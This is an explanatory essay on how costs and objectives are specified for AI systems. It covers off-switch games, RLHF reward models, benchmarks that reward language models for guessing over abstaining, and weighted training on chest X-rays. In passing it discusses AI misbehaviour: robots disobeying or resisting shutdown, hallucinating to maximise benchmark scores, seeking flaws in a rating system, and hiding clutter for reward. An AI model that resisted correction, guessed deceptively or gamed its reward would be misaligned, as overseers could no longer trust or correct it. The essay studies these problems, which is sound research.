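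The Berkeley group had already offered a partial answer in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). They show that if people sometimes give bad orders, a robot that works out their preferences and occasionally disobeys can do better than one that always obeys. But if the robot's model of those preferences leaves out something people care about, it disobeys too much. A robot whose model omits the vase, for example, may treat an order to go around it as a mistake. If the model includes irrelevant features, the robot obeys more, because it has more ways to make sense of an order. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend models that are too rich over ones that are too simple, and advise designers to err on the side of obedience for now.

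They also propose that a robot check its model against the orders it receives. In one version, the robot obeys for a trial period, then defers to people permanently if it has predicted their orders badly. Carey gives the counterexample of a robot whose model cannot tell a good action from a bad one. The robot passes the check because it predicts the human's choices perfectly in terms of its own model, and after the trial period it always takes the bad action. Rich models and checks should catch many omissions, but Carey is right that neither guarantees a working off switch.

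Later results add conditions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that with an imperfectly rational human, uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for the robot to leave the switch alone. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets the human and the robot each see things the other can't, and finds cases where giving the human more information makes the robot defer less. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot of this kind shuts down when it should if four conditions hold, including that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the robot must already be trying to maximize the human's utility, and that getting an AI system to do that is a difficult open problem.

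### Finding a cost ratio by comparison

A machine that asks people about costs needs questions they can answer. It can infer a cost ratio from a patient's risk threshold for a biopsy or from a doctor's choices between screening tools. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, show how to recover costs from such choices, which they call metric elicitation.

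Imagine three tools tested on the same 1,000 patients:

| Tool | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 200 |
| B | 10 | 120 |
| C | 20 | 60 |

A doctor who prefers B to A would rather accept 5 more missed cases than 80 more false alarms, so she must consider a missed case less than 16 times as bad as a false alarm. If she also prefers B to C, she must consider it more than 6 times as bad, so her two answers narrow the ratio to between 6 and 16.

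Only the ratio of the two costs affects decisions, so a single angle θ can represent it, with weight cos θ on catching cases and sin θ on avoiding false alarms. At 0, only missed cases matter, and at π/2 (a right angle), only false alarms do. The computer divides this range into four equal parts and finds the best classifier for each of the five endpoints. The doctor then makes four comparisons, one for each pair of neighboring classifiers. Her preference rises to a single peak and then falls as the angle increases, so her answers show which half of the range to keep. The computer repeats the procedure on that half.

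Each round of four comparisons doubles the precision. Finding the angle to within 0.02 radians takes 7 rounds, or 28 comparisons. The number of comparisons grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error, and Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate. The method still works if the doctor gives some wrong answers, as long as she does so only when the two classifiers are almost equally good by her own standards.

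An error of 0.02 radians is small for some costs and large for others. If a missed case is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the search could return any ratio from about 7.6 to 11. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the search might return a ratio as low as about 48. Even a tolerance of 0.0001 takes only 56 questions, but the data may not be good enough for the extra answers to help. In tests on real data, with a formula standing in for the doctor, the search missed the 0.02 target more than half the time on a dataset of 19,020 cases and 79% of the time on one of 569. The finest comparisons depend on differences between classifiers that are too small to detect with a limited number of cases.

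The totals for each tool, like Provost and Fawcett's two rates, don't show who suffers the errors, so the doctor can't express the view that missing a cancer is worse in a young patient.

### Learning a reward for every output

Language models need a different method, because a conversation has no short list of possible errors. According to Komisarenko, developers first train these models with cross-entropy and then fine-tune them with learned reward models. The fine-tuning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that fits these choices, usually by the formula

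P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 1 point more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. If A scores 2 points more, the prediction is 88%. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

Training a reward model, like metric elicitation, only requires people to make comparisons. Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt changes nothing, just as adding a constant to a column of the cost matrix doesn't. But the doctor's answers all concern one unknown ratio, so each round of questions rules out half of the remaining values. A reward model has to score every possible answer to every prompt, and a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments can produce about 10⁴⁷⁰ different answers of 100 fragments each. People can compare only a tiny fraction of them, so the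 reward model has to extrapolate, and no simple count of questions guarantees that it will do so correctly.

Optimization then makes the errors worse, because choosing the answer with the highest score favors answers that the reward model overrates. If 1,000 answers are equally good and the model's errors are random with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest-scoring answer will be overrated by about 3.2 points on average. By contrast, a small error in a cost ratio affects only cases near the decision threshold.

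In return, nobody has to list the costs in advance. A person who sees an insulting answer can reject it even if no designer thought of that insult, which partly solves the problem of costs missing from the matrix. This works only for faults that appear in the comparisons and that people can notice. It also doesn't preserve uncertainty about the objective. If the developers fit one reward model and then maximize its scores, they are again optimizing a fixed objective, although it came from data instead of a designer's table.

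Comparisons of single answers also give little information about how much worse one mistake is than another. Suppose that 99% of people prefer a correct answer to one with a typo, and 99% prefer the typo to advice that could kill someone. By the formula, each preference corresponds to a gap of about 4.6 points, so the deadly advice falls 9.2 points below the correct answer, which makes it only twice as bad as the typo. The reward model would therefore score a system that gives deadly advice one time in ten and is otherwise perfect, losing 0.92 points on average, higher than one that always makes a typo, losing 4.6. The doctor avoids this mistake because she compares whole tools and has to decide how many false alarms she would accept to prevent one missed cancer.

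## Language models that guess: pricing wrong answers against silence

A reward model has to score any answer to any prompt, but many questions people ask language models have one right answer. A grader who knows that answer can sort every reply into right, wrong, or "I don't know". Assigning a number to each outcome gives a test of factual questions a cost matrix again, one small enough to check by eye. In most popular tests, these numbers encourage models to make things up.

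### Why guessing pays

A hallucination is a false statement that sounds plausible. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). It replied 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

In the paper, Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech trace such errors first to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of it. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, so a model can know a person's birthday only if it has read it. Alan Turing devised a way to use the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. The researchers build on this to prove a lower limit on errors about facts like birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training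 text appear only once, a well-calibrated pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no mistakes.

Later training can teach a model to admit ignorance, and several methods reduce hallucinations. But developers compare models on benchmarks, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks in the paper give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Even a random date, with a one in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than admitting ignorance. The tenth benchmark, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" can still score lower than a fair answer that contains factual errors.

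Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of the paper, compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The bottom two rows here convert their results into points:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
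| Points per 100 questions if errors cost nothing | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Points per 100 questions if an error costs 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. Its additional answers were right only about 9% of the time, so abstaining on those questions had been reasonable.

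Accuracy is a proxy reward here. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but accuracy scores the last two the same. If a wrong answer should lose one point, switching from GPT-5-mini to o4-mini raises accuracy but lowers the true score, which makes accuracy and the true score a hackable pair as Skalse and colleagues define it.

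### A price for each wrong answer

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target t to the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Answering pays on average when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should answer only if its chance of being right is above the target. For three chances of being right, the average score for answering is:

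| Target | Penalty for an error | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% sure should therefore answer at the first three targets and stay silent at the last. The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above 67% confidence. The correct penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, which the 2026 version uses.

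This is the expected-cost rule with a row for abstention. With a target of 0.75, the table of benefits is:

| | Best answer is right | Best answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Give the answer | 1 | −3 |
| Say "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

The charity's table for sending a letter or sending nothing had the same layout.

C. K. Chow published this kind of rule for pattern recognition in 1970. If a right answer costs 0, an error costs 1 and rejecting the case costs d, the system should reject whenever the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds d. A confidence target of 0.75 is equivalent to a rejection cost of 0.25.

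The 2025 paper cites neither Chow nor Elkan. It compares the penalties to those in exams, such as India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT, and says that hallucination researchers have studied such penalties well. The 2026 version cites Chow and calls error penalties a "classic approach", but it still doesn't cite Elkan.

Kalai and colleagues claim two additions to this approach. One is to put the penalties into the main benchmarks, since separate hallucination tests have had little influence on which models look best. The other is to tell the model the penalty, which they call an open rubric. When the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains scores best if it is high, and a model that usually guesses scores best if it is low. Stating the penalty lets a single model do well in both cases by adjusting when it answers, much as Provost and Fawcett's company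 could keep its detectors and choose a threshold later.

When the penalty is stated, the language model also has to read it, judge its own chance of being right, and use both to decide whether to answer. Elkan's bank can instead multiply the costs by the probabilities in a line of code.

### How models respond to a stated price

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. Telling the models that an error would effectively lose them 1 point raised all four scores under that penalty, from 0.05 to 0.18 per question for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4. With one exception, the models also abstained more whenever the target rose.

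However, the models abstained far too little. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would have beaten them. A score below zero at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of a model's answers were wrong, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

Another experiment added a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. On the ordinary test, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, but with a stated penalty of 1, it raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30. The other three models showed the same pattern. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject the safeguard, even though it reduces errors.

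The wording of the instructions can matter a great deal. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried several on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. Their own prompt asked for a confidence score, listed principles such as telling the truth, and announced payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". Under these payoffs, answering is worthwhile only above 70%, because p − (1 − p) must exceed 0.4. For GPT-5 mini, the results were:

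| Instructions | Questions answered | Wrong, of those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Just the question | 97% | 53.3% |
| Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29.0% | 22.0% |
| Confidence, principles and payoffs | 56.4% | 35.5% |

A model that followed the payoffs perfectly would be wrong in at most 30% of its answers, so GPT-5 mini was still somewhat overconfident. But permission to say "I don't know" without the payoffs made it far too cautious. Zong and colleagues made the model guess wherever it had abstained, and found that with permission alone it had withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right, compared with about a fifth under the payoffs. Llama-3-8B, a smaller model, answered only 0.2% of the questions with permission alone.

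The full prompt doesn't always beat simpler methods. When Zong and colleagues instead had GPT-5 mini state its confidence and kept the same number of its most confident answers, 32.3% were wrong, slightly fewer than with the payoffs.

### Training with the penalty

Developers can also include the penalty in the reward during training. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) report doing this with Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, on questions from the TriviaQA and NQ-Open datasets. A right answer scored 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. These are Kalai and colleagues' scores multiplied by 1 − t, so the best decisions are the same.

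In an earlier phase of the project, they trained two versions of each of three open models, one with the penalty and one with a reward for accuracy alone, then scored both with penalties. The version trained with the penalty scored higher for every model on both datasets. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B averaged about 0.03 points per question after training with the penalty and −0.13 after training for accuracy alone. This is direct evidence for Kalai and colleagues' claim that rewarding accuracy alone encourages guesses that lose points when wrong answers are penalized.

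It was harder to make the model respond to the size of the penalty. The main experiment compared several approaches at targets of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which appeared in training. These figures combine the two targets:

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong, of those answered | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target stated in the prompt only | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
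| Trained with the stated penalty | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Trained with one fixed penalty | 46.3% | 31.0% | 23.4% | 58.5% |
| Original model's confidence, corrected | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Separate answer-checker | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

Training greatly reduced guessing, but when the target rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of TriviaQA questions that the model answered fell by only about 2 percentage points. The drop was about as large when the training reward had ignored the stated target. Results varied so much between training runs that Terven and colleagues could not establish that matching the reward to the target helped.

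They point out one way the penalty for wrong answers can lose its effect during training. The model produces eight responses to a question, and the algorithm reinforces those that score better than the others. Suppose all eight are answers, and two are right. At a target of 0.65, the right ones score 0.35 and the wrong ones −0.65. At 0.85, the scores are 0.15 and −0.85. The gap is 1 in both cases, so the model learns the same thing. The penalty affects what the model learns only if some of its responses to the question are "I don't know". The experiment didn't test this separately, so it may not be the main reason for the weak response.

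The best method kept the answering model unchanged and trained a separate checker to estimate the probability that each answer was right. The system showed an answer only if this probability was above the target. Elkan recommended the same order in 2001, estimating probabilities first and applying costs afterwards. On TriviaQA, the checker's error rate was 16.2% when the target set a limit of 35%, and 11.3% when the limit was 15%.

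On NQ-Open, the checker did worse than always abstaining. Terven and colleagues had adjusted its probabilities using TriviaQA questions, and the adjustment didn't carry over. Part of the shortfall comes from the grading, which counted an answer as wrong if its wording didn't match a reference. A reviewer who checked 150 responses found that 40 of those marked wrong were right. Correcting those grades left the TriviaQA result almost unchanged and raised the NQ-Open score to just below zero.

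Models may also fail to use what they have already detected. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten open models and found internal signals that helped separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt can't help much if the model's estimate of its own reliability is wrong or has too little influence on what it writes.

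### Who sets the price?

Even if a model responded perfectly to a penalty for wrong answers, someone would still have to choose the right penalty. Kalai and colleagues write that the ideal penalty might reflect real harms, but they call this impractical because harms depend on the problem, the application and the users. They want to grade models consistently, so they accept thresholds that are "somewhat arbitrary or even random".

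This is reasonable for a benchmark, which can test whether a model adjusts to several different penalties. In ordinary use, however, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. The model then has to infer from the question how harmful an error would be, or ask the user if the reply would change its decision.

A single penalty for all wrong answers would serve some users badly. Suppose half of a system's questions are about films, where the right penalty for an error is 1, and half are about drug doses, where it is 99. The system should then answer only when it is at least 50% sure about a film and 99% sure about a dose. With the average penalty of 50, the threshold is about 98% for both, so the system refuses to name a director when it is 95% sure but gives a dose when it is 98.5% sure. The charity would have made the same kind of mistake by using one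 threshold for all its donors.

The appropriate penalty for silence varies too, although the scoring always sets it at zero. Zong and colleagues give the example of an injured person who asks a friend how long they have to file a legal complaint. A friend whose only knowledge comes from television should say "I don't know", but one who has just filed a case in the same court might reasonably answer, especially when the deadline is close and the injured person can't afford a lawyer. With a penalty of 9 for an error, the confidence needed to answer is 90% if silence has no penalty, but only 50% if silence has a penalty of 4.

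Wrong answers to the same question can also differ in gravity. Kalai and colleagues note that overstating an elevator's capacity is worse than a small mistake in helping a student. Suppose a model thinks there is a 60% chance that an elevator can carry ten people and a 40% chance that it can carry only eight. Saying "eight" when the limit is ten costs 1 in wasted trips, saying "ten" when the limit is eight costs 100, and saying nothing costs 5:

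| Reply | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| "Ten" | 0.4 × 100 = 40 |
| "Eight" | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |
| "I don't know" | 5 |

The best reply is "eight", even though it is probably wrong. A single penalty for errors can never produce this reply, because the model answers "ten" if the target is below 60% and gives no answer if it is higher. Elkan's bank could refuse a payment that was probably legitimate, but a model graded this way can't act on the less probable possibility. The model could answer "at least eight", but a grader with one reference answer might mark that wrong.

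Some researchers have started to vary the penalty. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) penalizes confident errors more heavily, with a penalty of about 1.41 at 90% confidence and 1.05 at 30%. It also gives a larger reward for abstaining on questions that the model usually gets wrong. Across two models and three datasets, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 30.8%. But because the penalty depends on the model's confidence, two equally confident errors receive the same penalty even if one concerns a film and the other a medicine.

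### Counting errors in a long report

The method needs a grader who can judge whether each reply is right or wrong, which is much harder for a biography or a research report than for a date. Kalai and colleagues suggest treating a long reply as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods, though they add that it would be natural to consider the number of falsehoods.

The choice makes a large difference. Suppose a report contains 100 factual claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being right. The chance that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If one false claim makes the whole report count as wrong, the model should refuse to write it even at a target of 0.5. To meet a target of 0.9, each claim would need about a 99.9% chance of being right.

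If the grader scores every claim separately, the same report does very well. At a penalty of 9, it earns on average 99 points for the right claims and loses 9 for the wrong one, for a total of 90. But a model can then offset each false claim by adding nine obvious truths. This is much the same loophole as with Turney's repeated alarms.

Anyone who scores claims separately also has to decide what counts as silence. If a model leaves out a claim because its confidence is low, it earns 0 for that claim, the same as for "I don't know". A person who asks for a birthday and is told "I don't know" can look it up elsewhere, but someone reading a ten-page report may never notice that it omits a drug's most dangerous side effect.

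## Chest X-rays weighted 99 to 1: when the right costs train a worse model

When Terven and colleagues tried to stop a language model from guessing, their best method applied the penalty for errors to the model's finished answers and left the model itself unchanged. The economists David Autor, Andrew Caplin, Daniel Martin and Philip Marx found a similar pattern in image classifiers. Their paper *Misaligned by Design* (November 2025) assumes that the designer knows the right costs and examines whether training on them produces the best model.

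Many engineers assume that a model trained on a person's own objective will do better by that objective, because the objective influences what the model learns. Autor and colleagues call this the "aligned learning premise". For example, if missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it seems sensible to penalize the model 99 times as heavily for missing one.

### The experiment

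Autor and colleagues trained a neural network on 91,324 chest X-rays, each with a single label such as "pneumonia" or "no finding". In separate experiments, they gave one of four conditions 99 times the weight of every other class. They repeated this with a different kind of network on the two CIFAR datasets, which are standard collections of small pictures, emphasizing the hardest class in each (cats in one and maple trees in the other).

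The usual training loss for one image is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Weighted training multiplies this loss by the weight of the correct class, w. The alternative is to train without weights and then adjust the model's probabilities:

adjusted probability of class y = w(y) × P(y | x) / Σⱼ w(j) × P(j | x)

Suppose there are only two classes and the unweighted model gives a patient a 2% chance of pneumonia. The adjusted probability is (99 × 0.02) / (99 × 0.02 + 0.98), or about 67%, so the system reports pneumonia. It reports pneumonia whenever the original probability is above 1%, the usual threshold for costs of 99 to 1.

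Autor and colleagues ran each version five times and scored both on the same test images with the same weights. The weighted loss measures the quality of the probabilities, and lower is better. Utility counts correct labels, with 99 times as much credit for the emphasized class, and higher is better. The averages were:

| Emphasized class | Loss, weights in training | Loss, weights afterwards | Utility, weights in training | Utility, weights afterwards |
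|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Weighted training had the higher average loss in every row, even though it was meant to minimize exactly that loss. In every row except infiltration, its best run was worse than the other method's worst run.

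The effect on decisions was much smaller. For cats, applying the weights afterwards reduced the loss by 27% but raised utility by only 0.1%, because better probabilities often lead to the same label. Utility rose most for pneumonia, by about 6%. But only 0.3% of the training images showed pneumonia. At that rate the test set would contain roughly 55 cases, so a few images could noticeably change the result.

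For pneumonia, a model that ignored the weights both in training and afterwards did worse than one trained with them. The experiment therefore shows that training on the right cost matrix can work poorly, but not that designers can do without one.

### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating a classifier's two tasks, learning how likely each disease is and then choosing what to report. Weighting gives the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive for learning. "Incentive" here means how much the loss falls when the model improves, since training changes the model to reduce the loss.

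With weights of 99 to 1, the best thing for a two-class model to report is:

| Actual chance of pneumonia | Best report |
|---|---|
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 99.9% |

Because the reports are all high, learning which patients are ill reduces the model's loss only a little. Suppose that half of the patients have pneumonia, and that the model learns to divide them into a group with a 10% risk and a group with a 90% risk. This lowers the unweighted loss by 53%, but the weighted loss by only 31%. If only pneumonia cases had any weight, the model could minimize its loss by reporting pneumonia for everyone, without learning to tell patients apart.

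In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) turned this explanation into a general theorem about two-class problems. If weighting reduces the value of learning, and one of the two models is more informative than the other, then training without weights is at least as good for any set of costs, because someone who can apply the right decision rule is never worse off with more informative probabilities.

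The earlier screening example shows how a less informative model can raise the expected cost. A false alarm costs 1, a missed disease costs 9, and the threshold is 10%. Suppose one model divides 100 patients into two equal groups with risks of 1% and 15%. The hospital sends the first group home and treats the second as ill, at an expected cost of 47. A less informative model gives the groups risks of 7% and 9%. Both are below the threshold, so everyone goes home, at an expected cost of 72. No other threshold would bring that cost down to 47, because the second model doesn't separate the patients well enough.

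Gans warns, however, that weighting can increase the value of learning at very low probabilities, which may matter for a disease as rare as pneumonia was in these data. If 0.3% of patients have the disease and the loss is scaled as in the experiment, his formula implies that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn where the risk is below about 0.17% and weakens it above that.

This calculation is for two classes, but the X-ray model had to distinguish many conditions. Earlier research by Caplin, Martin and Marx on pneumonia alone found only small effects, and Autor and colleagues suggest that the problem grows with the number of classes. They may be right, but their experiments measured the models' performance, not the incentives, so the explanation is less well established than the result.

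Weighted training sometimes does better. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) found no consistent benefit from using costs in training on real datasets. On one of them, iNaturalist, weighting raised the paper's measure of cost from 10.39% to 11.08% when the pretrained part of the network stayed fixed, but lowered it from 9.34% to 8.77% when training could change that part too. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) considers systems that may assign only a limited number of cases to one class, and found that a classifier tuned with the limit in mind did better than one whose threshold was adjusted afterwards. So neither the aligned learning premise nor its opposite holds as a general rule.

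### Is this an alignment failure?

Autor and colleagues compare their two tasks to Hubinger and colleagues' distinction between inner and outer alignment. In their comparison, the inner problem is turning probabilities into suitable reports, and the outer problem is learning good probabilities from images.

The comparison is loose. Outer alignment, in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, holds here by construction, because the experimenters stipulated that pneumonia matters 99 times as much and wrote that into the loss. Inner alignment hasn't failed either, because a classifier that has learned too little about pneumonia is less competent rather than optimizing for a different objective from its loss function.

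Autor and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They analyze the classifier "as if" it were an optimizer, but say they do not claim that it is a "mesa-optimizer", Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. They think the term better suits reinforcement learning and large general-purpose models.

The experiment fits better with Kenton and colleagues' broader sense of specification, which includes how the designer trains the system. In that sense, a designer can write down the right costs and still misspecify the system by using them at the wrong stage. Wiener advised making sure that the machine has the right purpose, but the X-ray results suggest that a designer also has to know what training on that purpose will produce.

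### When users can't apply the costs

The case for adding costs afterwards assumes that someone will apply them correctly. Gans doubts that people always can. He cites an experiment in which radiologists received AI probabilities they knew were well calibrated. Many still overrode confident predictions with their own less accurate judgments. The researchers recommended giving many cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone.

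In Gans's model, a user can ignore the tool or spend effort understanding it, and a more informative tool takes more effort. Training on the costs is better if the effort it saves is worth more than the information it loses. In the screening example, a hospital with no tool would send everyone home at a cost of 72, and the more informative model saves 25 of that. If interpreting its probabilities takes doctors effort worth 30, they do better to ignore it. A weighted model that saves only 15 but takes effort worth 5 is more useful to them.

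Gans points out a limit to this argument. The designer could convert the more informative model's probabilities into a simple recommendation before showing them to anyone. If reading the recommendation also took effort worth 5, the hospital would get the full saving of 25 for that effort. Training on the costs is better only if the designer can't or won't do this. Otherwise the system can keep the separation that Russell recommends, with accurate perception first and costs applied when it acts.

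Gans also considers RLHF, which trains a language model on human preferences. He shows that this training improves the average quality of the answers if the reward is accurate and people's priorities stay the same. But the training may have to combine several aims into one score. Suppose one answer rates 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and another rates 0.6 and 0.8. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, the first answer scores 0.78 and the second 0.64. If the developer later puts 70% of the weight on harmlessness, the first scores 0.48 and the second 0.74. A model trained hard on the original weights will nearly always give the first answer. A developer who had kept a model that produces both could choose between them using the new weights.

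### The loss function as a chisel

Autor and colleagues question whether designers should train on the true costs, but they still treat a loss function as a way to express what a person wants. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2022) rejects this view in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. In his view, a loss function is "a tool which chisels circuits into networks", so it doesn't have to resemble the goals the designer wants the network to learn.

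He bases this on how training works. The computer calculates a loss for each example and uses it to adjust the numbers inside the network. With a weight of 99, a pneumonia image pushes those numbers 99 times as hard as it would with a weight of 1. The network never receives the loss function, and nothing in this process guarantees that it will adopt low loss as a goal. Turner uses "loss" and "reward" almost interchangeably here, so his objection applies to reward functions too.

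A dog trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. Rewarding lifted paws helps produce the behavior the trainer wants, even though the trainer doesn't care about lifted paws themselves. Turner also argues that people don't simply pursue whatever their brains find rewarding. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is acting on values that past rewards helped form, not trying to get more reward.

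Turner thinks building an AI that did aim for a high score would be dangerous. An AI that wants high ratings for making diamonds has a reason to look for mistakes in the rating system, whereas one that wants diamonds does not. The first kind would be safe only if its designers could write a rating system that even a superintelligent machine could not fool. Turner thinks writing such a system is extremely hard and unnecessary.

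He gives the example of an AI that is rewarded for reaching a gold coin at the end of each maze. The same rewards would fit an AI that seeks any metal disk. If training produces one that seeks gold coins, it doesn't matter that the reward didn't specify gold. Hubinger himself has said that the "biggest mistake" in the inner and outer terminology was to assume that the right approach is to find an aligned loss function and then build a model that optimizes it.

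The X-ray results support a modest version of Turner's claim, because the loss that best expressed the stipulated costs did not train the best model. But his objection applies much less to a cost matrix that a system uses when making decisions. Elkan's bank multiplies probabilities by costs and picks the action with the lowest expected cost, so the matrix directly determines its decisions. If an entry is wrong, the bank will act on the wrong number, regardless of how the classifier learned its probabilities.

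Turner concedes that in chess it is fine to reward winning and let training work out the rest. He also agrees that, other things being equal, it is better to reward good behavior and penalize bad. One reader of his essay accepted that a loss function doesn't determine an AI's goals, but argued that this makes alignment harder because designers have even less control than they thought. Others dispute how widely his claim applies. *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites an argument by the writer gwern that many reinforcement-learning algorithms do optimize for reward.

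The best reply to Turner holds whether or not AI systems want reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares three predictions: that powerful AIs will seek reward, that they will have a mixture of learned habits, and that they will have almost arbitrary long-term goals. All three assume that an AI with such motivations would behave in ways that score well in training. The objective therefore still matters, because it determines which behavior training selects. If hiding clutter earns more reward than cleaning it up, training will favor systems that hide clutter, whatever their motives.

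People also need an objective to judge the result. Autor and colleagues could rank the X-ray models only because they had decided how much a missed pneumonia matters. A hospital that compared the models by accuracy might choose differently. Turner's argument gives designers a reason not to assume a model has adopted its training objective, but they still have to decide what counts as a good outcome.

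Selecting AIs by their behavior doesn't fully resolve Turner's worry. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that systems that behave almost identically in training can act very differently in use, depending on their motives. If every maze in training ends with a gold coin, an AI that wants gold and one that wants any metal disk will earn the same reward. Their behavior will differ only when they find something like a silver coin.

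## Agents that game their rewards: outcomes no matrix lists

An AI whose goal is to get any metal disk does something its designer never considered when it encounters a silver coin. A classifier can't surprise its designer like this, because it can only output labels from a fixed list. The damage from small errors in its cost matrix is also limited.

### How much a wrong number can cost

Suppose that every entry in the written matrix is within e of the true cost. For a given case, let T(i) be the true expected cost of choosing label i, and W(i) its expected cost according to the written matrix. Let w be the label that the system chooses, and b the label that is truly best. Then:

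1. T(i) and W(i) differ by at most e for every label, because both average their entries with the same probabilities.
2. W(w) ≤ W(b), because the system chooses the label with the lowest written cost.
3. T(w) ≤ W(w) + e ≤ W(b) + e ≤ T(b) + 2e.

Choosing by the written matrix therefore costs at most 2e more per decision than the best choice. The loss can reach 2e. For example, if the matrix gives two labels an expected cost of 10 each, but the true figures are 11 and 9, then e is 1 and the system may lose 2 by choosing the first. Usually the loss is smaller. The hospital that wrote down 8 instead of 9 also had an e of 1, but it lost at most about a ninth of the cost of a false alarm on any patient.

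The bound holds however capable the classifier is, as long as its probabilities are right. Better information never makes the best available decision worse, so a more accurate classifier does at most 2e worse than the old one on average.

But e is the largest error in the table. If a designer writes 0 for a harm whose true cost is 1,000, e is at least 1,000, and the bound allows a loss of 2,000. The bound doesn't cover outcomes missing from the table.

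This problem is much worse for agents. A classifier with k labels has k possible outputs, but an agent that chooses among a actions at each of T steps has aᵀ possible sequences of actions. In one simulation that Pan and colleagues used, the agent decides each day whether to tighten, loosen or keep pandemic restrictions. Over 200 days, there are 3²⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁵, possible sequences. A language model can produce even more different answers that are 100 word fragments long.

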